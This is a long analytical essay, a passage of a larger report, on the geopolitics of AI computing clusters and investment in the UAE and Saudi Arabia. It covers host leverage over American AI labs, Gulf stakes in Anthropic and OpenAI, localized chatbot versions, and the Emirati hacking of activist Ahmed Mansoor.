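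Training a rival frontier model takes a much smaller share of the world's computing. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes 100 MW as large but no longer enough for frontier training. On the slower path in the EPRI and Epoch AI forecast, the largest training runs grow from 100 MW in 2025 to about 220 MW in 2026 and 1.1 GW in 2028. Each stage of Stargate UAE would therefore be about big enough for one frontier run when it opened, and would hold between 0.5% and 2% of the world's computing.

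But a developer with less experience than OpenAI also needs skilled researchers and computing for experiments. The five leading American laboratories each had between 615,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. G42's yearly 100,000 chips, if they were all GB300s, would add about 250,000 H100-equivalents a year. At that rate, G42 would need two and a half years to match what the smallest of the five, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing has been growing about fourfold a year. With only its own chips, G42 might train one strong model but would struggle to keep up. If it took over the whole gigawatt in 2028, it would have slightly more computing than OpenAI had in 2026.

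A thief who steals a finished model's weights doesn't have to train the model and needs only enough computing power to run it. How many copies a site could run depends on the model and the task, but OpenAI's figures indicate the scale. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents to serve around a billion users. At that ratio, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could serve nearly 300 million people.

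AI agents that work continuously use far more computing than people who ask occasional questions. Suppose each agent needed one H100-equivalent, an assumption that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The first phase could then run 250,000 agents, the full gigawatt 2 million, and a 5 GW campus 10 million, which is about ten times the number of Emirati citizens.

Whether the number of copies or the share of world computing matters more depends on what the copies do. In a long contest over research or economic output, the United States could run many times as many copies of the same model, so a Gulf state with 2% of the world's computing would be a minor competitor. In a cyberattack, a few hundred thousand capable agents might do great damage before anyone could respond. The first 200 MW, about half a percent of the world's computing, could be enough for such an attack.

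## The argument that Gulf clusters give autocracies leverage

Opponents of the Gulf projects argue that a government can gain power from an AI cluster on its soil even if it never steals a model or launches an attack. It could threaten to cut off computing that an American company has come to need, as oil producers once did with oil. It could also use the chips and skills it acquires to train its own models. Opponents also argue that once one American company builds cheaply in the Gulf, its rivals might have to follow, even if none of them wanted the industry to move there.

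### From a sudden seizure to everyday dependence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case against Gulf clusters famous in June 2024 with the essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to transform science and the balance of military power within a few years, and asked whether Americans really wanted "some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship" to control the infrastructure for the next Manhattan Project. In this version of the argument, a host with physical access could suddenly copy the model weights, or seize the whole site when it believed a breakthrough was close.

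*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a paper for the Washington think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this view a strategy of control because it would keep the best AI technology within a small club of allies. Others want to sell American AI as widely as possible, or to trade it for concessions. Much of the disagreement is about timing. Even a short lead is worth a lot if breakthroughs are near and come abruptly, but if AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, holding back chips mostly loses customers.

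Winter-Levy's historical parallels are Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 and the nationalization of Western oil interests by Iran and Saudi Arabia in the 1950s. The Saudi date is wrong, since the kingdom took over the oil company Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980. A more relevant precedent for data centers is from 1950, when the Saudi king threatened to nationalize Aramco and its American owners agreed to hand over half of the profits.

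In May 2025, just before President Trump's trip to the Gulf, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) applied the argument to the deals then under negotiation. Their Foreign Policy article, *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, focuses more on dependence than on seizure. The United States spent half a century trying to escape its reliance on Middle Eastern oil, which distorted its foreign policy, and they argue that it should not enter into a similar dependence again.

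Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also doubt that the Emirati and Saudi governments are reliable partners. Both have spied on American citizens. The Emirati and Chinese air forces have trained together in Xinjiang, and Saudi Arabia moved closer to Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Beijing usually objects when a country rejects Chinese technology, but it did not protest when G42 dropped Huawei. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy find this revealing, presumably because it suggests that China didn't think it had lost much. But the silence is weak evidence, since China may also have kept quiet to protect its other business in the UAE. Despite their doubts, they proposed a limited deal under conditions.

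### The Compute Coalition

The same two authors, with Teddy Tawil, proposed an alternative in *The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 report for Carnegie. They define the coalition as "a loose network of partners" that can together build, deploy and govern transformative AI. It needs no formal structure, and its members don't have to agree on everything.

The report doesn't list the group's members, but it counts the electricity of Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and India along with that of the United States. The group is well ahead of China only because it includes India. Yet the control strategy that Winter-Levy described in 2024 would have excluded India, as well as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because its interests were too loosely aligned with American ones. India qualifies for the newer group because it is a democracy.

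Most of the report's data comes from a financial model of a 100 MW data center in ten countries. The model adds up costs and revenues over twelve years, plus the value of the business at the end. An American site is worth about $10 billion, and opening it a year late reduces that value by $550 million. Doubling the electricity price costs $441 million, while cooling the site in a hot climate costs only $60 million more than in Finland.

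The UAE ranks first, with a site worth 3.5% more than an American one, mainly because a typical project there starts running after 22 months, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These estimates predate the war with Iran. If the war delays construction by six months and moderately raises building and insurance costs, the Emirati site is worth 1.7% less than the American one. With a year's delay and higher costs, it is worth 7.8% less.

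Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust the trends more than the exact figures, and they have moderate to low confidence in the timelines outside the United States. Stargate UAE was announced in May 2025, so by their 22-month estimate its first phase would not be late until after March 2027.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy have also changed their position on energy. In 2025 they called worries about American power supplies overblown. In the report, written a year later with Tawil, they say the United States "cannot build the AI future alone", partly because physical limits are too tight. They thus concede a good part of the supporters' case. They still want American companies to work in the Gulf, but would put much more of the new capacity in allied democracies.

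Most of their recommendations are about speed. They want governments to charge developers fees as projects advance through the grid queue, since people in the industry say developers drop two thirds of requests once they have to pay. They also want faster permits for projects that bring clean power or pay for grid upgrades. They oppose spending public money on cheap electricity or tax breaks for an industry that is already profitable.

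The report recommends that countries share a fast track for screening investments, work together on critical minerals and safety research, and adopt common rules for testing AI systems and reporting incidents. The proposal that would affect the Gulf most directly is an export system that gives coalition members easier access to chips. This would resemble the Biden administration's diffusion framework, but Washington might negotiate it with allies instead of imposing it. In the model, an American site would overtake an Emirati one if American projects sped up by nine months, so a fairly mild preference could be enough.

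### A host makes a demand

A company can invest elsewhere until it builds, but after that it can't easily move its money, and the host country can ask for better terms. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain, and Aramco's owners experienced it in 1950. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the same with data centers, and compare large hosts to members of OPEC. They think a host with even a single-digit share of the world's computing could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline.

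In 1973–74 Arab producers took about 7% of the world's oil supply off the market, and the price roughly quadrupled. But other oil producers could not expand quickly, whereas the AI industry might replace even the whole Abu Dhabi campus within weeks. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* (2026) adds that nobody can capture computing at a single place, because it depends on chips, software, energy and data centers together. Computing is more vulnerable than oil in one respect, because nobody can store it for later the way importers keep reserves of oil.

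The threat is more serious for a single company. Suppose an AI company has 10 GW of computing capacity, some of it in one Gulf state. The host demands early access to every new model for its security services and threatens to cut the power if the company refuses. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW site brings in nearly $200 million a month, or about $2 billion a month per gigawatt. Suppose also that the company's capacity elsewhere doubles every year, which is slower than OpenAI's recent growth. If the company loses a share *s* of its total capacity, it returns to its old level after log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) years.

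| | 5% in the Gulf (0.5 GW) | 25% in the Gulf (2.5 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lost computing at first | $1 billion a month | $5 billion a month |
| Time to return to the old level | 27 days | 5 months |
| Total shortfall until then | $0.45 billion | $13 billion |
| Host's lost rent, if it owns only the buildings | $60 million a month | $310 million a month |
| Host's lost income, if it also owns the chips | up to $1 billion a month | up to $5 billion a month |

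A host with 25% of the company's computing can do 29 times as much damage as a host with 5%, because the shortfall is larger and lasts longer. At 5%, the company can refuse the host's demand for early access and pause some experiments for a month. At 25%, it would have to ration its products for months while competitors kept growing, and it might well decide that granting early access was less harmful than rationing.

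These figures understate the harm to the company in one respect, because it must use growth it had planned for other purposes to replace the lost capacity. It stays behind its plans until it has built a replacement, which takes about two years for a typical American site. Renting could be quicker, but few owners have 2.5 GW to spare. At the Carnegie model's cost of delay, $550 million a year per 100 MW, the company would lose $2.75 billion a year for the smaller holding and $13.75 billion for the larger. That is probably too low for a shutdown, because a company that loses a working site may already have paid for its chips, while a company whose building is late often hasn't received them yet.

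How much the host loses in a shutdown depends heavily on who owns the chips. A host that owns only the buildings loses about a sixteenth as much as the tenant. If G42 owns the chips in Stargate UAE, as Epoch AI thinks likely, a shutdown would leave tens of billions of dollars of G42's own equipment idle, and OpenAI could stop paying for it. Emirati ownership of the chips therefore reduces the dependence problem but worsens the capability problem.

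A host that switched off a laboratory's cluster would also lose future tenants, and both Gulf governments are counting on those tenants. An open shutdown is therefore unlikely except in a serious crisis. Small private demands are a more realistic danger, because a company with a quarter of its computing at stake might grant them rather than report them. Spreading the Abu Dhabi campus over several sites would not reduce this danger, since the same government would control them all.

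### What Washington could withhold

Supporters reply that the host depends on the United States at least as much as the United States depends on it. AGSI, which published Marks's analysis of the Saudi plan, describes the relationship as an exchange of American chips, models and cloud platforms for Gulf energy and capital. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* calls American approval "a continuing condition of many Gulf projects". Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* treats the deals as a source of American leverage because they tie the Gulf states to American technology.

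Much of this is right. Unlike a seized oil field, which keeps producing, a seized AI cluster soon falls behind. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace chips every four years. At that rate, if a country's chips were evenly spread in age, an American embargo would leave another quarter of them overdue for replacement each year. The models also need frequent updates from their American developer. Washington could also withhold weapons and military protection, which the Gulf monarchies need more than data centers.

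But the host can act much faster than most American penalties take effect. It can cut the power within hours, while a chip embargo would take years to do serious damage. Withdrawing software or military support would work sooner, but Washington wants to keep its bases in the Gulf and contain Iran, and it is unlikely to risk either over one company's contract. It also gave up a routine means of pressure when it relaxed the UAE's license requirements in July 2026.

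The reply is therefore convincing against the threat of outright nationalization and against almost any demand from a state that hosts 5% of a company's computing capacity, but it is much weaker against a modest demand from a state that hosts 25%.

### Chips and skills for the host

The capability argument depends on what the host state can keep for its own use. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would let the Gulf states develop leading models, strengthen their surveillance and hacking, and perhaps gain systems essential to military advantage within a decade. In a 2024 paper, Winter-Levy adds that competition with China already pushes American developers to cut corners on safety, and that a third or fourth contender would leave everyone less time for testing.

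A cluster that OpenAI rents and operates gives the host little of this, because OpenAI keeps the weights and the training methods. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say only that hosting may help attract researchers, and Ireland's long experience as a host is not encouraging.

Chips that G42 or Humain own are more useful to them, but G42's quota alone is too small to keep it level with the leading American laboratories. According to i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026), the UAE is not trying to compete directly with the United States in the most advanced models and chips. A government can change its aims faster than anyone can remove its chips, so this is only modestly reassuring.

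A Gulf state could do a good deal with a model a year or two behind the best, and it can already download capable Chinese models for free. The chips therefore mainly add the ability to run a model on a large scale. Limiting who trains models in the Gulf does not address that, because a cluster built only for inference offers the same ability.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also feared that Gulf AI could erode Israel's military advantage over its neighbors. Israel does not seem deterred by this risk. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that Israel, the UAE and Qatar are all deepening their AI cooperation with the United States.

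### Whether rivals would have to follow

The competition argument applies even if Washington allows chip sales only to American companies. If one laboratory gets cheaper or faster computing in the Gulf, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect every other developer to feel pressure to do the same. Each might reasonably judge its own 5% share harmless, but together they could move a large part of the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described similar pressure over Gulf investment in a 2025 memo to staff.

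Carnegie's own model makes this look less compelling. A company could match the 3.5% advantage by raising its revenue by about 2%, and the war could easily erase that advantage. If American projects slowed by a year, the United States would fall to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Companies would then have good reason to build abroad, but three of those four countries are democracies.

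The pressure would be much stronger if a laboratory could not get enough computing anywhere else. In a severe shortage, a company would not be choosing on price, and turning down a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi might force it to release a weaker model. American politics could produce such a shortage. Several state legislatures have considered bills to block new data centers, and some members of Congress want a national moratorium. Essaid (2026) argues in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* that uncertainty over American policy and trouble at Nvidia could give Gulf technology companies an edge.

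Silicon Valley has not rushed to the Gulf so far. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) describes it as exploring whether to move some of its demand abroad, and OpenAI's lease in Abu Dhabi was still unsigned in September.

### Refusal and the Chinese alternative

If Washington refused the Gulf states, they could turn to China. Saudi Arabia has already done so on a small scale. Winter-Levy reports that, facing limits on American chips, it expanded its joint ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. In Abu Dhabi, according to Emirati sources, Chinese officials cited the long wait for American licenses under Microsoft's deal with G42 as proof that the United States was arrogant and unreliable.

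Chinese companies already sell ordinary cloud computing in the region. Defense One (2025) reports that a venture between Alibaba's cloud business and Saudi Telecom runs data centers in Riyadh that serve ministries, banks and shops. An article in War on the Rocks says Huawei benefited when new American rules added reporting and review requirements for high-risk training on American clouds. Huawei's data centers in Riyadh offered local capacity that was simple to buy.

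These cases support selling cloud services and inference chips to the Gulf without long delays. CSIS goes further, calling China a viable alternative for AI platforms and infrastructure, partly because China does not tightly regulate chip exports. But Huawei has too few chips to make China a viable alternative for a frontier training cluster. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy concluded in 2025 that Beijing could not make a significantly better offer, and that is still true for large clusters.

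### Democracies and autocracies

Soliman classifies partners by whether they build on American or Chinese technology rather than by whether they are democracies or autocracies, and concludes that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have shown they prefer American technology. The deals, Soliman told the BBC, "are more about China than about the Gulf". Both sides of the debate agree that computing brings power. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* predicts that capital, energy and compute together will define national power, but Soliman doesn't expect Gulf governments to use that power against the United States.

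Whether a country holds elections is a poor guide to whether it will side with Washington, as India's long habit of dealing with rival powers shows. Democracies and Gulf autocracies also do business together. France would be an important member of any democratic coalition, yet MGX is its partner in a large AI campus. AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* (2026) recommends that European governments partner with Gulf states to diversify their suppliers of computing.

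The form of government matters more once a dispute has begun. In Abu Dhabi, one family controls the government, the security services and G42. The family could make a demand in private, and no opposition party or independent newspaper would be likely to expose it. A company in Germany could challenge its host in court and in public. Microsoft's agreement with G42 provides for arbitration in London, but that would help little because an arbitrator cannot restore a cluster's electricity. Soliman can fairly answer that an autocrat can keep a promise for decades, while the United States has changed its chip rules for the Gulf several times since 2023. That makes the Gulf states steadier partners while relations are good, but it gives their tenants no extra protection in a dispute.

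Democratic governments could misuse AI as well. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors most likely to use AI to seize or abuse power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, and democracies with advanced AI come second, ahead of undemocratic countries that merely host large data centers. Repression used to need many people, some of whom would refuse to take part. With AI, it needs very few, so a democratic government could get around its own safeguards. Host countries rank lower because they can run frontier models but cannot develop better ones, though Amodei notes that they could in principle seize the data centers.

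This argument shows that a cluster isn't safe just because it is on American soil, but it doesn't justify building in the Gulf. An American company remains subject to American law when it operates in Abu Dhabi, so building there adds a second government that could misuse the cluster without removing the first. Amodei sees some benefit in building abroad if companies from democracies control the sites and the extra capacity helps them compete with China, but on balance advises caution about very large data centers in countries with weak legal protections. Amodei thinks smaller ones carry little risk but doesn't say how large is too large, and the plans for Abu Dhabi range from 200 MW to 5 GW.

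## Gulf money, AI company decisions and the values in AI systems

A Gulf government can gain influence over an American AI company without hosting any of its chips. MGX, the Emirati state investor, owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and Emirati state companies also buy AI services. This influence could affect a company's decisions, such as where it builds and what it lobbies for, or the answers its models give. There is little evidence so far that Gulf investors have changed a company's decisions. There is more evidence about what influences models' answers, and it suggests that local law and government contracts do, rather than the location of the chips.

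### Influence without a board seat

An investor who already holds shares can't easily take the money back but can decline to buy more. Executives who expect to need another funding round may drop a criticism or grant a favor without being asked. An internal message or contract tying a decision to an investor's wishes would be good evidence of this. It would also be suggestive if a company changed its position after the money arrived while similar companies without Gulf money did not. Timing alone proves little, because AI companies are nearly always raising money.

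A Gulf host can pressure a company that depends on a site there by threatening to cut off its access. Signs of such pressure would be concessions the company made only to the host, such as early access to new models or exemptions from its usage rules. No American laboratory is known to have much of its computing in the Gulf yet, so this prediction can't be tested.

Local law is the easiest route to document. A government can order a company to block certain answers or hand over records, and anyone can check for blocked answers by asking a chatbot the same questions from Dubai and from London. Since November 2025, OpenAI has let business customers store their data in the UAE. Storing data in a country gives that country legal control over it (Cabral, 2025). The storage location affects customers' privacy but does not change the model.

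A company's fear of losing a market is harder to detect than a direct order, because the company acts before anyone gives one. Researchers would have to find a chatbot that omits more than the law requires, or a company that avoids criticizing one government while criticizing others for the same conduct.

### Dario Amodei's memo

The best record of an executive weighing these pressures is a Slack message, obtained by WIRED, that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sent to staff in July 2025. In it, he said the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Anthropic had at first ruled out Gulf money on moral and national security grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

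Amodei still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East. He argued that handing authoritarian governments the AI supply chain is dangerous because they could use it to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. He thought a narrow, purely financial investment was different. Such an investor earns a return but gets no chips or model weights.

Amodei's reason for taking the money was its scale. In passages quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he put the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more and said that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He conceded that the investment would enrich dictators and that he wasn't thrilled about this, but he called never letting a bad person benefit "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

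Amodei also saw a danger in future funding, because investors who might join later rounds would have "some soft power" that would make their other requests a bit harder to refuse. He suspected that the largest sums would come only with such requests attached. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to any of them, probably still many billions, and to refuse if investors asked.

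The rest of the argument was about competitors. Anthropic had pushed to keep big data centers out of the Middle East because, without a central authority to block them, companies would gain by getting ever closer to Gulf governments. That effort had failed, and Amodei believed that most rivals were now comfortable moving even 5 GW training runs to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. He thought Anthropic had to make up some of the resulting disadvantage. He expected accusations of hypocrisy, but thought it was consistent for a company to argue that nobody should do something and then reluctantly do it once everybody else does.

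The distinction between taking Gulf money and training on Gulf clusters is sound, since a shareholder can't cut off a data center's power. The argument about competitors is weaker. If rivals' behavior justifies taking the money, it could later justify renting the cluster, and only Anthropic's own resolve would prevent that. Amodei also seems to have overestimated how quickly rivals would move. Seventeen months later, no laboratory had reported a frontier training run in the Gulf.

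### What Anthropic has accepted and built

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025. Anthropic (2026) announced that MGX co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026 and that QIA also took part. GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists MGX among the significant investors in the $65 billion round that followed in May, and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA invested again. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November.

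Emirati investors owned part of Anthropic before the memo. In 2024 the estate of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold most of its Anthropic shares for $884 million, and the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala was the main buyer. Since FTX was the seller, Anthropic could still say that it had not taken the money itself. Saudi money may also have reached the company indirectly. Phenomenal World reports that a Saudi state fund has backed the investment firms Coatue and Founders Fund, both of which helped lead Anthropic's February round.

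MGX told Bloomberg that its Anthropic shares showed an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on November 19. That gain would have equaled about 2% of the company at its May valuation of $965 billion, but it is weak evidence of how much Anthropic needed MGX's money. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX planned to contribute hundreds of millions of dollars in February, which would be at most about 3% of the round. Early shares have also risen enormously. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* describes a Dubai property developer who bought $50 million of FTX's Anthropic shares, now worth $3 billion. At that rate, a $340 million purchase in 2024 would account for MGX's entire gain.

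A stake this small carries almost no formal power. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the seven founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors, elects the other four. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the stock, but their shares carry no general vote. Even if all of MGX's shares carry votes, a 2% stake would probably have less than 2% of the general vote.

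Going public also made Anthropic less dependent on any one investor. The company estimates that it will keep about $117 billion from the share sales, more than Amodei's minimum estimate of the capital available in the whole Middle East. It will probably need to raise more, because it has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. But it can now raise money on the stock market, where MGX is one buyer among many. Gulf investors therefore have less soft power than they did when Amodei wrote the memo.

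Anthropic has announced no data center in the Gulf. It has signed more than a dozen preliminary leases for US sites totaling over 1 GW, according to a report in The Information summarized in Iran Herald's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. The News International's *Anthropic hires 8 for Asia-Pacific data center expansion* (2026) describes compute jobs in Australia and Japan. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Australian investor Macquarie and Singapore's GIC will own and fund new American data centers that Anthropic rents. GIC also helped lead both of Anthropic's private rounds in 2026. If being both shareholder and landlord gives a foreign state investor leverage over Anthropic, Singapore is better placed to gain it than the UAE.

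It is unclear whether Gulf money has made Anthropic quieter. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) criticizes a May 2026 policy paper in which Anthropic warned against authoritarian governments, focusing on China, but did not mention that Abu Dhabi owns part of the company. The Intercept thinks the Emirati stake and its influence are probably small. Anthropic declined to comment. Soft power could explain the omission, but so could China's position as the rival Washington cares about most.

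Some evidence suggests that the prospect of Gulf money did not silence Anthropic. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which warns about very large data centers in countries with weak legal protections, came out in January 2026, weeks before MGX co-led the funding round. If MGX asked for silence, it didn't get it. A better test would be a dispute in which Anthropic had to criticize the UAE by name or refuse it as a customer. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX have set up their systems so that staff can use Anthropic's models, though the records can't show how much staff use them.

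### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI has been warmer toward the UAE. When it announced Stargate UAE, it described the wider program behind the cluster, OpenAI for Countries, as "rooted in democratic values", and spoke of building a "democratically powered AI network". The description is defensible if it refers to an American company working under American law, but it doesn't fit the UAE, whose citizens cannot vote out their rulers. A political adviser quoted in MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* expected Emirati limits on speech to apply to OpenAI as they do to everyone else.

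Gulf influence, if it appears anywhere, is more likely to appear at OpenAI than at Anthropic. MGX backed OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024 and bought more shares a year later. It has since co-led a $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI. In early 2026, Sam Altman was reportedly seeking $50 billion or more from Gulf funds. OpenAI had not gone public by late November, so it relies more on private investors than Anthropic now does. OpenAI also sells to the UAE and may yet rent a gigawatt of capacity there.

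MGX and QIA both joined a $20 billion funding round for xAI, now part of SpaceX, and the Saudi company Humain invested $3 billion. Phenomenal World also reports that xAI will soon train its own models in Saudi Arabia. Humain could then be both xAI's investor and its host.

MGX owns shares in all three laboratories, so it has less reason to favor one. It has also invested in SpaceX, which rents computing to Anthropic. But its money gives it access to the leaders of the whole industry, and it will have more to invest. Its first fund closed with $49 billion, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports a target of over $100 billion in assets.

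### MGX and the Trump family's crypto business

MGX also has business ties to the family of President Trump, whose administration decides which chips the UAE can buy. Shortly before the inauguration in January 2025, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial for $500 million. The Trump family leads this cryptocurrency company with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later.

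MGX's own $2 billion deal came about two weeks before Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The money went into the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, although Phenomenal World describes the deal as an investment in World Liberty. MGX paid in a digital dollar that World Liberty issues, so World Liberty can earn interest on the real dollars that back the coins. At 4%, that would be about $80 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in circulation.

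The White House has denied any conflict of interest and said Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. World Liberty said neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the sale of the 49% stake. Trump said he didn't know about the sale and that his family handled the business. The New York Times, which investigated the Binance deal and the chip agreement together, found no evidence that anyone explicitly offered one in return for the other.

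The administration would probably have eased chip exports to the Gulf even without the payments. It withdrew the Biden-era limits for every country and made chip deals with Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and many American technology companies wanted the sales. The July 2026 export rule is harder to explain this way. The UAE's status as a defense partner is a plausible reason to upgrade the country, but a weaker reason to include a sentence favoring license applications that involve MGX. Internal records showing who asked for that sentence would be much better evidence than the order of events. If the payments did help, American conditions on Gulf clusters are less reliable than they look, because the officials who enforce them answer to the president.

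### Who trains, owns, hosts and filters a model

A model's values show in what it refuses to do, which facts it mentions and which political opinions it treats as reasonable. They come mostly from training, including post-training, a later stage in which the developer uses examples and ratings to teach the model how to behave. OpenAI publishes the behavior it intends for its own models in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. Whoever operates the finished model can also give it standing instructions or add a separate filter that blocks some questions and answers.

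People who talk about "American AI" or "Gulf AI" often do not distinguish between who trained a model, who controls its weights, where it runs and whose rules limit its answers.

| System | Trained by | Weights controlled by | Runs in | Rules on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for the UAE public | OpenAI | OpenAI | Any OpenAI site | OpenAI's, plus Emirati law |
| Planned ChatGPT for the UAE government | OpenAI, working with G42 | Presumably OpenAI | Probably the UAE | OpenAI's, plus limits agreed with the UAE |
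| OpenAI's open models in Saudi Arabia | OpenAI | Anyone with a copy | Saudi Arabia | The operator's, plus Saudi law |
| K2 Think | Alibaba, then MBZUAI | Anyone with a copy | Anywhere | The operator's, plus local law |

MBZUAI's K2 Think is the most mixed case, an Emirati model built on a Chinese one, so no single country's values explain its answers.

### The Emirati version of ChatGPT

The clearest case of a Gulf government shaping an American chatbot is a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI has been developing with G42 for the UAE government. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict content. One unnamed person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. The details were still open in February 2026, and it isn't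 clear whether the Emirati government pilot reported in November uses this version.

OpenAI would make the changes through post-training, because retraining the whole model would cost too much. Post-training is cheap enough that many governments could ask for a local version. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* argues that the project proves models are cultural as well as technical products.

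The public in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, with restrictions on content that Emirati law prohibits. OpenAI published its rules for local versions, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), on the same day as Albergotti's report. Under these rules, localization may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why.

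These promises are useful because a user who knows that something is missing can look for it elsewhere. But OpenAI makes them only for products it offers directly to consumers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has the same limitation, and its rule that localization may not override its main principles has an exception for legal compliance. A chatbot for Emirati ministries may not count as a consumer product, so the promise about the balance of facts may not cover the version that worries critics most.

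In every deployment, OpenAI bans the use of its models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or eroding participation in civic processes. A government chatbot that told citizens their country had no need of elections might break the rule on civic participation, but one that avoided the subject when civil servants raised it probably would not. Outsiders would need access to the government version to find out which it did.

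There is less evidence from Saudi Arabia. Phenomenal World reports that OpenAI's most advanced open models run in data centers there. Anyone can download and retrain these models, so a Saudi company could make its own version without asking OpenAI, on servers in Saudi Arabia or in another country.

Albergotti expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media. A model's answers are somewhat unpredictable, users can trick it into ignoring restrictions, and small open models can run on a phone. This is probably true for determined dissidents, but most people will use whatever model their school or ministry provides and will rarely test its limits.

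### Whether location can change a model's values

Moving a model to Abu Dhabi doesn't change its values, because the same weights produce essentially the same answers there as in Virginia. Likewise, if OpenAI chose the training data, ratings and rules in San Francisco but ran the computation in Abu Dhabi, the model would learn what OpenAI had chosen to teach it.

The local laws that affect an AI system's answers are mostly those of the user's country. Before Stargate UAE had opened, OpenAI planned to apply Emirati content rules to ChatGPT users in the UAE, and it would have to do so even if every server were in Texas. The server's location would matter if the UAE regulated everything computed on its soil. OpenAI has said the cluster could reach up to half the world's population, so such a rule could affect a user in Nairobi. The UAE is not known to have asked for this, and OpenAI could serve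 such users from another country if it had the capacity.

Physical access is a more direct route. Someone who copied the weights could post-train a version that served the host government, though OpenAI's other customers would still get the original. Replacing the original with an altered copy would affect them, but OpenAI could detect the swap by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with its own record. Tampering with the data during a training run would be harder to notice, but it would require people inside the operation, and the host would lose its tenant if OpenAI found out.

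Dependence could have the widest effect. A company with a quarter of its computing in one Gulf state might soften its main model's answers about that state everywhere, because angering the host would be expensive and a single global model is simpler to maintain than several versions. No law would require the change, and the answers would carry no notice of it. Researchers could check for it by asking successive versions of the model the same questions about the UAE, Saudi Arabia and comparable countries where the company has no data centers, and seeing whether only the answers about the hosts became gentler.

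## Surveillance and human rights

The governments that host these clusters have spied on their critics for years and imprisoned people for what they wrote. Opponents of the Gulf projects fear that more AI chips would make the spying far more effective. AI could well do that, but keeping gigawatt clusters out of the Gulf would not prevent it, because using AI to read every text message in a country the size of the UAE would take only about 1% of the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi.

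### Ahmed Mansoor

In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati blogger and human rights campaigner, received two text messages with a link that promised secrets about torture in Emirati prisons. He sent the link to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, instead of clicking on it, and the group opened it on its own phone. Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) describes how the link used three previously unknown software flaws to take over the phone and install what appeared to be Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells only to governments. Pegasus can record calls, switch on the microphone and camera, and copy even encrypted messages, because it reads them on the phone itself.

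Citizen Lab named the UAE government as the likely operator. It inferred this from the high price of such flaws, the fact that NSO sold only to governments, and earlier attempts to use German and Italian spyware against Mansoor.

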